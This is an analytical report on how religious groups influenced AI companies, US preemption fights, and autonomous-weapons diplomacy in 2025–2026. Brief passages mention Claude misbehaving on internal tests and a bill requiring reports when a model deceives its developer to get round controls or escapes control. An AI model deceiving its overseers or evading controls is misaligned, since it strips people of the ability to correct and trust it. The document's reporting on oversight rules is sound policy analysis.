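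On 30 and 31 March 2026, 15 Christian scholars met Anthropic staff at the company's headquarters in San Francisco. One of them, Greg Cootsona, who runs AI and Faith, described the meeting in the organisation's *Near the Room Where it Happens*. They discussed how Anthropic trains Claude, the moral frameworks it gives the model, and some economic and ethical effects of its work. An anonymous participant said they spent most of the time with the interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the models. According to Business Report (2026), some staff didn't want to rule out that they were creating a being to whom they owed a moral duty, while others didn't find the idea useful.

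Cootsona tells a story that shows how hard it is to turn religious advice into training. Anthropic staff told the group about an earlier discussion of what Claude should say to a user in despair. A Catholic suggested reminding the person that they are a child of God and that repentance offers a way back. A Buddhist thinker said that the problem is attachment and that people have no soul. Someone proposed training Claude to integrate the two perspectives, and Cootsona wondered how anyone could do that.

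Sam Altman faces the same difficulty. He has said that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view, but the belief that something has a soul cannot be averaged with the belief that it does not. A chatbot could instead ask which tradition the user follows and answer from that, but it would be applying a further principle, that people should get their own tradition's advice. Many believers would reject this principle for questions such as abortion. Altman would also have to choose the weights. Weighting by number of believers would favour Christianity and Islam, while weighting every tradition equally would give a small faith as much influence as either.

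The anthropologist Webb Keane raises a more basic objection in the Associated Press's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026). He thinks that treating religion as a rule book suits faiths built on scripture, mainly Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Companies that extract moral principles from every tradition may therefore distort those that consist more of ritual and relationships. This criticism may apply less to Anthropic, because its staff have asked how people acquire good character as well as which rules they follow.

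The clearest result so far of Anthropic's consultations with religious and cross-cultural groups is an experiment with ethical reminders. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, published in May 2026, reports that the company had met people from more than 15 such groups. In one session, scholars of neuroscience and character formation discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used it just before consequential actions. In experiments that built the tool into Claude's decision process, the model misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests.

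Anthropic gave no figures and said it was still working out how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to reflect. A third version of the tool that made Claude pause but returned a neutral message would help to separate the two. It's also unclear how much religion contributed to the result, because the idea came from specialists in neuroscience and character, and Alcoholics Anonymous has mentors and confessors as many religions do.

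Anthropic did not announce that it had put the tool into a product. It said only that it hoped the conversations "might inform" the constitution, Claude's training and the behaviour it chooses to test. According to the public record, the meetings had led to a promising experiment by May 2026, but to no identified change in a document or product.

### The Faith-AI Covenant

Anthropic and OpenAI both sent representatives to the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable, in New York in spring 2026. The roundtable was organised by the Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva-based group that works on extremism and human trafficking. Religious participants came from groups including the Hindu Temple Society of North America, the Baha'i International Community, the Sikh Coalition and the Greek Orthodox Archdiocese of America. The organisers expected to hold more roundtables in Beijing, Nairobi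 and Abu Dhabi.

Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who later entered British politics, is a key partner in the project. She wants it to produce a "set of norms or principles" that companies will follow, and told the Associated Press that "regulation can't keep up with this" (in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*). She sees the same problem as the pope, but her solution leaves the regulatory gap open because companies may ignore norms that aren't binding. The covenant had no agreed text when the roundtable met. Diana Gerson, a New York rabbi who took part, pointed out that religious communities have different priorities, which suggests that the final principles may be about as general as those of the Rome Call.

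A meeting in Beijing could be more valuable than the text, because the labs are racing partly against China and few other religious projects on AI plan to hold discussions there. But Chinese developers would need to attend.

### Theologians in the Pentagon case

Religious scholars sided with Anthropic in an ethical dispute with the US government. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The government cancelled a $200 million contract and designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts, according to Crux's *Prominent Catholic thinkers pen brief for embattled AI giant Anthropic* (2026).

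Fourteen Catholic scholars filed a brief supporting the company. In the version for the federal appeals court in Washington, the Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) argued against each use separately:

- **Surveillance.** People have a right to privacy because their relationships are part of their dignity. Mass surveillance also breaks the principle of subsidiarity, since it moves the power to watch and judge people from local bodies to a remote central one.
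- **Autonomous weapons.** Under Catholic just war teaching, someone has to judge whether an attack is proportionate to its military goal and whether it spares civilians. These are judgements of practical wisdom, which the scholars distinguish from "mere pattern matching". A weapon that attacks without a human decision can therefore never meet the conditions.

The second argument is stricter than Anthropic's. The company objected that current systems are not reliable enough, a problem that better engineering could fix. The theologians would object however reliable the systems became. Brian Patrick Green, one of the brief's main authors, told Crux that Anthropic and the Church might at some point disagree about this, but "for now our visions align".

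The scholars can't have caused Anthropic's refusal, because they wrote in support of it afterwards. It's also hard to see their influence on the courts. In August a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). A judge could reach both conclusions without any view on just war. In September a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

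In April, 20 religious leaders had also asked Congress to set legal limits on autonomous weapons. Axios (2026) linked their letter to concern caused by the Anthropic dispute. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the campaign group that hosts the 2025 letter on preemption, also published this one.

### What believers and theologians add

*Good Faith Design* (Lutz, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 48 religious people and experts from 11 faiths. Nina Lutz, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, did the research during an internship at Microsoft. The interviewees found that seemingly neutral technologies contain secular assumptions. This is useful to designers, because a team with no religious members might never notice such assumptions. Lutz also ran an exercise at Microsoft in which Seattle-area faith leaders searched AI systems for harms.

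In *Bringing Religious Values Into Design*, Conwill, Levis Scheirer and colleagues (2026) tested whether engineers need theologians. They interviewed eight theologians who specialise in Catholic social teaching and eight software engineers with no strong religious affiliation. Each participant received a handout explaining six Catholic principles, such as solidarity and subsidiarity, and describing 12 software designs, seven for social media and five for language models. One design stops a chatbot from presenting itself as human. For each principle, the interviewer asked which designs the participant would choose in order to follow it, and why.

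The theologians and engineers mostly gave similar answers. Where they clearly differed, more theologians than engineers thought the design served the principle in question. Six theologians but only one engineer thought that a less humanlike chatbot served solidarity, and all eight theologians but only three engineers thought that explaining a social media algorithm served human dignity. The engineers usually took their reasons from the handout, while the theologians added points that were not on it. For example, four theologians and one engineer connected subsidiarity with a company's responsibility to build ethical limits into a model for everyone. The other engineers mostly associated subsidiarity with local control, which is only half of the principle.

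These differences deserve some caution. The researchers made 72 comparisons, across twelve designs and six principles, and found three statistically significant differences, about as many as chance alone could produce. The theologians also chose more designs overall, perhaps because of their profession. One engineer remarked that a developer can follow only one or two designs well. A historian of Catholic social teaching, whom the researchers had recruited by mistake, understood the principles much as the theologians did but rarely thought a design embodied one.

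If the main finding holds up, a good handout can give a company much of what it needs, but it will need theologians for the rest. However, the participants didn't face deadlines, budgets or competitors. An engineer who fully understands solidarity may still have to ship a humanlike chatbot because users prefer it to a rival's.

### Publicity, distraction and sincerity

Critics make two complaints about the companies' meetings with religious leaders. The more familiar is that the companies want good publicity. Asked about this charge of "ethics washing" in Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, Green, who attended one of Anthropic's March sessions, said that the company was sincere as far as he could tell and that religious thinkers would quickly spot a pretence. Meghan Sullivan, a Notre Dame philosopher who also attended, thought Anthropic engaged with religion more rigorously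 than other technology companies she had talked to.

Green said that some participants initially wondered whether Anthropic was looking for political allies, according to a Washington Post passage in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI be a ‘Child of God’?*. This was a fair question because the company was fighting the Pentagon at the time. Green had signed the court brief two weeks before the meeting, so he already agreed with Anthropic about something important, and his testimony carries less weight than an opponent's would.

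The Oxford ethicist Carissa Véliz doubts that it makes sense to ask whether executives are sincere. She would rather look at what companies do and what their business model rewards. That seems right, and it doesn't automatically count against Anthropic. Refusing the Pentagon's terms cost the company a large contract, which is a lot to give up for publicity. But within about a month of that refusal, it also cited competition as a reason to drop its commitment to pause. Its conduct in early 2026 fits a company that takes ethics seriously and still feels unable to stop racing, much as Chris Olah described at the Vatican.

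The other complaint is harder to answer. Rumman Chowdhury, who was the US science envoy for AI under President Biden, called the meetings "a distraction" at best. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected that the meetings are based on the assumption that companies will build these systems, and deal only with how to make the result good. "We need to question whether we want to be building these things at all," Baker said. Green's reply about sincerity doesn't answer this complaint, because a sincere company can still set the wrong agenda. In an account of the March meeting, for example, Cootsona writes at length about Claude's character but mentions no discussion of whether Anthropic should develop it more slowly.

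Participants could answer that they can do both. Green works on Claude's character and opposes autonomous weapons in court, and nobody has shown that clergy who visit a lab stop campaigning for laws. They might campaign better because they would know more about the technology. Advising companies would distract religious bodies from legislation if it used up their limited staff time. In September 2026 the US Catholic bishops formed an AI task force and were engaging both technology leaders and lawmakers, according to *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns* (Christian, 2026). How the task force divides its time would be a good test of whether religious bodies can do both.

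### Who pays, and whether it matters

Company invitations and campaign grants can both affect which religious people the public hears, as well as what those people say. Suppose one pastor in five wants to prohibit superintelligence, and a foundation pays for 20 of those pastors to travel, write and meet reporters. None of them has changed their mind or said anything insincere, but the public will think a prohibition has much more support among pastors than it does. Asking the pastors whether the money influenced them would not reveal this distortion.

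Some funding comes from outside campaign groups. Lilly Endowment, a large American foundation, supports a network at Notre Dame on faith-based AI ethics, according to Movieguide's *Will Giving AI Chatbots Spiritual Guidelines Really Make a Difference?*. It also helps to fund the Associated Press' religion coverage, as the agency disclosed under its story on the Faith-AI Covenant. The Future of Life Institute supports AI and Faith's project for congregations, and members of AI and Faith advise Anthropic. The institute wants superintelligence prohibited, while Anthropic is competing to develop frontier AI, so the two influences may partly cancel out.

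Some evidence suggests that the institute does not control its partners. Moore launched a letter insisting that America must win the AI race the same day he shared a platform with Tegmark, who campaigns against that race. The G20 Interfaith Forum's paper left out a prohibition on superintelligence, although Jones was one of its lead writers. Pope Leo received the September appeal for red lines but did not include the one on superintelligence in his encyclical.

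Stronger evidence of lost independence would be drafts in which the funder wrote the key sentences, a grant that required a particular position, or a religious leader who changed position soon after receiving money. A researcher could also compare funded leaders with unfunded ones of the same denomination and rank. The milder positions of the World Council of Churches and the Southern Baptists can't be used for that comparison, because their wording had to pass a vote.

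Disclosure would make all of this easier to judge. American appeal courts require outside parties to state whether anyone else wrote or paid for their brief, and the Catholic scholars declared that only they and their lawyers had done so. Letters to Congress need no such statement. The court rule, though, covers only who wrote and paid for a brief, not who employs its authors. Brian Boyd, another of the brief's four main authors, was the Future of Life Institute's US faith liaison by May 2026. His biography in the March filing includes his academic posts and his consulting for a journal, but not the institute. He may have taken the job later, and there is no sign that the institute had any part in the brief.

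## Religious voices in United States AI law

Republican leaders in Congress tried twice in 2025 to stop the states from regulating AI. Religious groups campaigned against both attempts, and both failed. If religious voices have changed American AI law anywhere, they most likely did so here, because they made a specific request before a decision and got what they asked for. But attorneys general, governors, unions, parents and Steve Bannon made the same request, so religious groups may not have decided the outcome.

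A religious appeal has a documented effect if a lawmaker changes a vote or a clause and there is evidence that the appeal was a reason. It makes a plausible contribution if the people deciding receive it in time and then do what they were asked to do. If the link is weaker than that, a match between the appeal and the outcome may be coincidence.

### The moratorium of 2025

The House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into President Trump's tax and spending bill. Such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that don't affect the budget. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal grants, so that states that regulated AI would risk losing money. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that this backfired. Opponents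 warned that states could lose money from the whole $42 billion federal broadband programme, not just the $500 million set aside for AI.

The Logos & Sofia coalition also called the broadband condition "coercion" in its letter of 23 June 2025, arguing that if internet access is a public good, Congress shouldn't use it as leverage. Fourteen people and one organisation signed, including an imam, Abdullah Antepli of Duke University. Catholic bishops and Latino evangelical leaders wrote to the Senate too, according to The Christian Post's *Catholic bishops, Evangelical Latino group oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill*. But they wanted senators to reject the whole bill, over immigration and poverty programmes as well as AI.

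The moratorium nearly survived in a weaker form. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed it, agreed with Cruz to cut it to five years and exempt some state laws. The exemptions covered child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's likeness without consent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*. However, a state law would lose its exemption if it put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. On 30 June, more than 130 organisations told senators in a letter that this wording could still defeat state laws on children's safety. Blackburn withdrew from the deal that night. IAPP's *A view from DC* concludes that the letter appears to have prompted her reversal.

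A few hours later the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz himself voted to remove it, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The deal had collapsed the night before, so the outcome may have depended on what changed Blackburn's mind.

Other opponents had more obvious ways to influence senators than the faith leaders did. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* counts 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among these opponents. Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* describes how conservative activists also campaigned hard. One activist, Mike Davis, urged Bannon's viewers to call their senators and said he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral.

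| Opponents | Scale | Why they might have mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Child-safety and consumer groups | More than 130 organisations in one letter | Blackburn withdrew the same day, apparently over the clause they criticised |
| State attorneys general | 40 | They enforce state laws |
| Republican governors | 17 | They could tell senators of their own party what their states would lose |
| State legislators | Opponents in all 50 states | They write the laws in question |
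| Conservative activists | A few well-known figures | They had an audience of Republican voters, and Davis could reach Trump |
| Labour unions | Several | They speak for organised workers |
| Faith leaders | Two letters | They could make a moral case to members of both parties |

Davis has an interest in taking credit, but he describes a specific message and identifies its recipient. His story also fits the reporting in Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) that Trump never took a specific public position on the moratorium. No faith leader seems to have given a comparable account.

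The bishops' letter allows a rough comparison because the same religious leaders objected to several parts of one bill, including the AI moratorium and the immigration provisions. Congress removed the moratorium but passed the bill with its immigration provisions, so religious opposition wasn't enough on its own. Governors, attorneys general and a wavering Republican senator also opposed the moratorium.

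The faith leaders may still have contributed. In a letter that reached congressional leaders a week before the vote, the coalition asked them to remove the moratorium. It also asked them to protect children from "predatory digital environments" and to protect people from non-consensual pornographic imagery, subjects close to those Blackburn tried to exempt. But child-safety groups were asking for much the same, so the similarity doesn't show whom Blackburn was listening to.

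### The argument of the November letter

The second attempt drew more religious opponents than the first. The letter of 24 November 2025 starts from the principle that people closest to a community are often best placed to judge its needs. Catholics would recognise this as subsidiarity, but the letter bases it on democratic government and the American founders, so people of any faith could sign. It adds that states have often tried out policies that later helped the whole country.

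In a passage MacKenzie quotes, the letter argues against Congress blocking state laws without passing its own: "Such a prohibition would not create order. It would create silence." Large technology companies would then make the decisions that lawmakers no longer could. Blocking state laws in this way would deliberately create a regulatory gap by removing binding rules that already exist. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group, had made a secular version of the same argument in June, when its coalition warned that companies would get "no rules, no accountability, and total control".

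The letter makes two arguments against overriding state laws. The argument about the gap would lose its force if Congress passed strong federal protections, which the signatories said they wanted, but the argument about closeness would still apply. The closeness argument is persuasive for AI in schools, courts, hospitals and homes, the letter's own examples, because those differ from place to place. It is much weaker for the training of frontier models, since a model that helps someone attack a power grid is not a local matter.

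The letter appeals to people who value "competition, innovation, and American leadership", and tells them to avoid centralising power in a few hands. It doesn't criticise the AI race, and a supporter of rapid AI development could accept all four of its specific aims, which are to protect children, victims of sexual imagery and workers, and to preserve the states' freedom to experiment.

The technology industry's main reply is that companies can't follow 50 different sets of rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an industry association's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the figure depends almost entirely on the association's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. The association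 also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Even 131 laws could burden a small company, and the letter doesn't address that problem.

Nineteen of the signatories are rabbis. The others include Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals, leaders of Mormon Women for Ethical Government, the head of a Buddhist AI initiative, and an editor at 9Marks, a Baptist ministry. Two come from Liberty Counsel and its political arm, both part of the Christian right. Antepli, the imam who signed in June, is not on the list, and neither is any Catholic bishop.

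Some signatories, including Brian Patrick Green and Michael Toscano, are better known for their work on technology than for religious leadership. Toscano runs a technology programme at the Institute for Family Studies, and MacKenzie's announcement of the letter cited a poll from that institute as evidence of public opposition. The letter and the poll were therefore not entirely separate signals for members of Congress.

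### The defence bill and the president's order

On 18 November, Trump complained of overregulation by the states and called for "one Federal Standard", according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). MacKenzie's *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA* describes a late attempt by Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, to add preemption to the annual defence bill, although neither chamber's version had contained it. Nobody had published the wording of the new proposal, so the faith leaders could object only to preemption in general, which may explain why they reused so much of their June letter.

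They also wrote as part of a wider campaign. On the same day, 280 state lawmakers from 43 states sent their own letter. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *280 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* counts 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent among them. The advocacy group publicised both letters and kept a public list of opponents of preemption, so the shared date was probably deliberate.

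Two days later, Matsui and other House members sent the letter that cited faith leaders' opposition to the earlier moratorium. The members gave more attention to reports that chatbots had encouraged suicides, and named 16-year-old Adam Raine. They had already decided to oppose preemption and were using the faith leaders to persuade other people.

On 2 December Scalise gave up on putting preemption in the defence bill, telling reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it and that Republicans were looking at others, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) describes fierce opposition from Democrats and from several Republican lawmakers and governors. That opposition may have been enough by itself to keep preemption out. Unlike the tax bill, the defence bill couldn't pass the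 Senate on a simple majority, so Republican leaders needed some Democratic votes.

Campaigners credited a coalition. MacKenzie, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, lists state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers, without saying which mattered most. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* points instead to AI's growing unpopularity, which makes politicians wary of doing favours for AI companies. The two explanations are compatible, but the second gives any particular letter a smaller role. The faith leaders are less likely to have influenced the outcome here than in June, because Democrats had the votes to block the measure and had opposed it before the letter arrived.

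Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that the defence act Congress passed that December does include a whole title on AI and other emerging technologies. However, the act did not change state AI laws.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some of the money left in the broadband programme. In June, the Logos & Sofia coalition had asked Congress to reject this kind of condition, and for five months it seemed to have succeeded.

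Religious people inside the administration didn't prevent the order either. In Transformer's *Can the Pope spur meaningful action on AI?*, Toscano said that many executive branch staff, especially religious ones, felt increasingly at odds with the administration's direction on AI. These staff had much better access than the signatories of an open letter, so their apparent failure suggests that the White House was harder to influence than the Senate, where opponents of preemption could look for a single wavering Republican.

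### The letter from Trump's allies

In May 2026, more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon and the activists Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser, signed a letter asking him to require "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems before deployment. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the conservative group Humans First organised the letter. The signatories warned that AI might help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets, and compared the technology to nuclear systems and aviation.

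This went further than the evangelical letter of May 2025, which had asked Trump for an advisory council, because an approval system would make companies wait for permission. It also went further than the White House wanted. Axios reported that even officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval.

The passages Axios quotes contain arguments based on national security and distrust of "unelected elites", but no religious arguments. Humans First's slogan, that technology should serve humans and not replace them, resembles what the popes have said. But the idea is common among people who worry about AI, so the resemblance is not good evidence of Church influence.

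The letter's influence is uncertain as well, because the White House was already considering stronger AI rules. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Bullock finds the shift most noticeable among Trump officials, who had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI. On this account, Mythos had made the White House more open to regulation before the allies wrote. The allies still haven't got what they asked for, since the accord that AI companies signed in September commits the companies to audits without penalties.

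### The encyclical in Congress and the states

On 2 June 2026, eight days after Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, the Jesuit Conference of Canada and the United States wrote to congressional leaders about what the document meant for AI policy (Desciak, 2026, *Jesuits to Congress*). Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act.

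The draft bill came out ten days after Leo's letter by coincidence. It covered workforce training, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards as well as frontier models, which is too much to write in ten days. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* places it after a frontier safety bill in Illinois and a White House order on AI security. The draft's plan for independent organisations to verify safety resembles Leo's call for independent oversight, but his letter came too late for the sponsors to have taken the idea from it.

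Later claims of influence are harder to dismiss. In June the National Catholic Register, citing Catholic policy experts, reported that the encyclical was entering conversations about children's online safety and labour regulation in Congress and state legislatures. A congressman from Silicon Valley endorsed the encyclical in August, according to *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* (McLellan, 2026). An endorsement shows that a politician expects to benefit from agreeing with the pope, or at least not to be harmed by it.

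Father Kellerman pointed out in an interview with America Magazine that Pope Leo says things like "protect children" but doesn't say whether a national law should preempt state laws. A senator who wants one strict national law to protect children and a governor who wants to keep a state law could therefore both claim to be following the encyclical. Kellerman thinks the Church has to avoid both technical instructions beyond its expertise and principles too vague for lawmakers to use.

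According to the National Catholic Reporter, Elham Tabassi, who directs the AI initiative at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, doubted that it would drive "any sort of legislation" but thought it could influence important conversations. An earlier Brookings commentary, *Pope Leo's moral stance on AI could encourage greater oversight* (2026), was more hopeful about the long run and imagined historians crediting Leo decades later. That is possible, since *Rerum Novarum* also took decades to affect labour law, but such a prediction can't be evidence about 2026.

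Leo has also spoken to lawmakers directly. In August he asked a group of Catholic legislators to establish oversight of AI so that it serves the common good (Arocho Esteves, 2026, *Pope urges lawmakers to protect families as AI reshapes daily life*). Before the encyclical, an unnamed State Department official told Transformer that "we are actively talking to the Vatican". Both are evidence that the Vatican has access to policymakers, though the second could equally mean that American officials hoped to influence the pope.

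Religious groups don't always use religious arguments, which makes their influence harder to trace. In September a ministry of the United Church of Christ, a Protestant denomination, joined eight civil rights, housing and consumer groups in writing to Senate leaders to oppose a clause that would let financial firms test AI under sweeping exemptions from existing law (Common Cause et al., 2026). The groups based their argument on evidence of racial discrimination, including research in which leading language models steered Black homebuyers to areas with fewer economic opportunities.

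Nobody seems to have identified a hearing or floor speech in which a member of Congress said a religious appeal had changed their mind, or a campaign in the November 2026 midterms that drew on such an appeal. Candidates had little reason to campaign on the encyclical when so few voters ranked AI as their most important issue, and Leo's quarrel with Trump gave Republicans another reason to avoid it.

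### Incidents, insiders and the September slowdown calls

By late September, close to 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July statement asking the US government to help make a coordinated slowdown possible. Christian reports that the signatories by then included Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark.

Here the industry seems to have influenced the Church's experts. Green, who advises the Vatican on AI ethics, told Christian that people closest to the technology know best what it can do, so others should respect their judgement. Ten months earlier he had signed a letter telling Congress that people closest to a community know its needs best. The two views are compatible, but Green would have lawmakers listen to parents and teachers about chatbots in schools and to engineers about frontier models.

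The September calls had no immediate effect on Trump, but they may have had more elsewhere. On 24 September, ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) reported that nearly half the states were asking for regulation because of risks to national security and infrastructure. Those reasons look more like a response to security incidents and industry warnings than to faith leaders, who had talked about dignity, children and work.

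The text of the main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, supports the same conclusion. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July, and it applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers would have to report "critical safety incidents". *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines these as theft of or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to get round controls. A new under secretary of commerce would receive the reports and license independent bodies to verify safety.

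All of these had worried AI researchers for years, and none was on the faith leaders' list. If religious appeals had been the main force behind the bill, it would probably deal with children or workers first. Those subjects dominate the conversations where Catholic experts say the encyclical is being heard. So religious influence on laws about how people use AI is plausible, but incidents and insiders are a much stronger explanation for what moved the debate on frontier safety.

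That explanation doesn't cover the two defeats of preemption in 2025, because Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in came in 2026. Those defeats were due more to concern for children, the interests of state governments and suspicion of technology companies, all of which religious leaders shared and helped to express.

### From a ceiling to a floor

The Great American AI Act revived preemption in a narrower form. It would have blocked state laws on developing AI for three years but left states free to regulate its use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This division fits the faith leaders' argument about closeness fairly well. A state could still protect pupils from a chatbot, but would leave regulating the training of frontier models to the federal government.

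Many opponents of the 2025 proposals still objected. MacKenzie reports in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress* that more than 200 lawmakers from 42 states wrote to Congress against the bill's preemption clause. Bullock thought that the bill contained the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but that the clause made it worse than nothing. The FRONTIER Act, as the sponsors introduced it in July, still barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting.

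On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a summary that turned this into a floor, so stricter state laws would survive. The November 2025 letter had asked for almost exactly this, a federal framework that would strengthen the states' role rather than replace it. Trahan had also signed Matsui's letter, which came two days after that one and cited faith leaders.

That is the closest documented link between religious opposition and the wording of a federal bill, but it is weak. Matsui's letter named faith leaders only once, in a long list of opponents, many of whom wanted the same change. Trahan also released her summary just after an election that gave Democrats the House, which reduced her need to compromise with supporters of a ceiling. The faith leaders may have contributed, but she could easily have reached the same position without them.

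By the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws, and states were still passing them. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, had signed a broad AI law that spring, although the industry association had asked him to veto it. Trump's order was still in effect, but his task force could challenge state laws only in court. Trahan had not yet published the full text of her revised bill. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take their seats in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

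## International rules, autonomous weapons and the nuclear comparison

The pope has his own diplomats in arms control negotiations, whereas faith leaders who want something from Congress have to petition it. The Holy See belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The treaty's members have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. They decide by consensus, so in principle the Holy See could block a text as easily as the United States could.

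### The weapons passages of the encyclical

Pope Leo XIV discusses AI in war in paragraphs 197 to 200 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. CCJR (2026), a network of centres for Christian–Jewish relations, reproduces paragraph 197, where he argues that autonomous weapons are getting easier to deploy. He says this makes war more "feasible" and less subject to human control, so countries may use force when it isn't a last resort. He wants the "most rigorous ethical constraints" on military AI, partly "to avoid a race to develop such arms".

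Leo credits the point about feasible wars to the Holy See, so his diplomats had made it before he did. In November 2026 they cited his encyclical, which gave more authority to a position the Vatican had held for over a decade.

Paragraph 200 contains three requirements, which the US bishops' conference, the USCCB, summarises:

- Someone must be able to trace each decision to a human person through a clear chain of responsibility.
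- Lethal force must stay under "self-aware, responsible human control", and armies may not delegate it to automated processes.
- The world's countries must build a shared framework that curbs the arms race and protects civilians and infrastructure.

An army could satisfy the rule on responsibility without satisfying the rule on control. It could name an officer who answers for whatever a swarm of drones does but never decides on any particular attack. It could also have a tired operator approve each target in two seconds, which looks like control but provides very little. Leo addressed that case in October 2026, when he said that human oversight of force must be "effective, informed, and responsible" (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*). An operator who can't tell why the system chose a target isn't informed.

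These rules are much easier to turn into law than "disarming AI". A lawyer can draft a duty to keep records of who approved an attack, and a court can check whether an army kept those records without anyone having to prove the army's motives.

### The Holy See's wording and everyone else's

Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then the Holy See's envoy in Geneva, told the first expert meeting in May 2014 that autonomous weapons could never replace human moral reasoning. The Holy See argued against all such weapons in a working paper it submitted in 2016, *Elements Supporting the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

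Its paper for the convention's review conference in November 2026 is more selective. InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) reports that the Holy See wanted an immediate moratorium during negotiations and then a binding treaty. The treaty would ban systems that select people as targets or that could cause casualties by accident, and would regulate the rest. A ship's gun that selects and shoots down incoming missiles on its own could therefore stay legal. Two weeks earlier, Leo had simply urged governments to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

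The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, had recommended nearly the same division in 2021: ban weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and regulate the others. If either body borrowed from the other, the Vatican probably borrowed from the ICRC. In August 2026, Silverman reports, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres used religious-sounding language for the same rule. They warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", meaning "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines".

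| Text | Standard for the human role | What it would ban |
|---|---|---|
| *Magnifica Humanitas*, paragraph 200 | Responsible human control | Delegating lethal force to automated processes |
| Holy See's working paper, November 2026 | A person who can answer for the decision to kill | Systems that select people or could cause accidental casualties |
| ICRC's position | "Meaningful human control" | Systems that target people or are unpredictable |
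| Geneva experts' draft text, 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Systems that can't comply with the existing laws of war |
| Pentagon directive, 2023 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | No category of autonomous weapon |

The differences in the middle column matter. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) again urged states to preserve "meaningful human control", which implies that some control is always necessary, whereas "appropriate" judgement might, in some circumstances, mean very little judgement. Leo's own wording is slightly ambiguous, and a diplomat who wanted to use it in a treaty would have to choose between "oversight" and the stronger "control". The English version of his October address has "oversight", but in Italian he said *controllo*, which can mean either.

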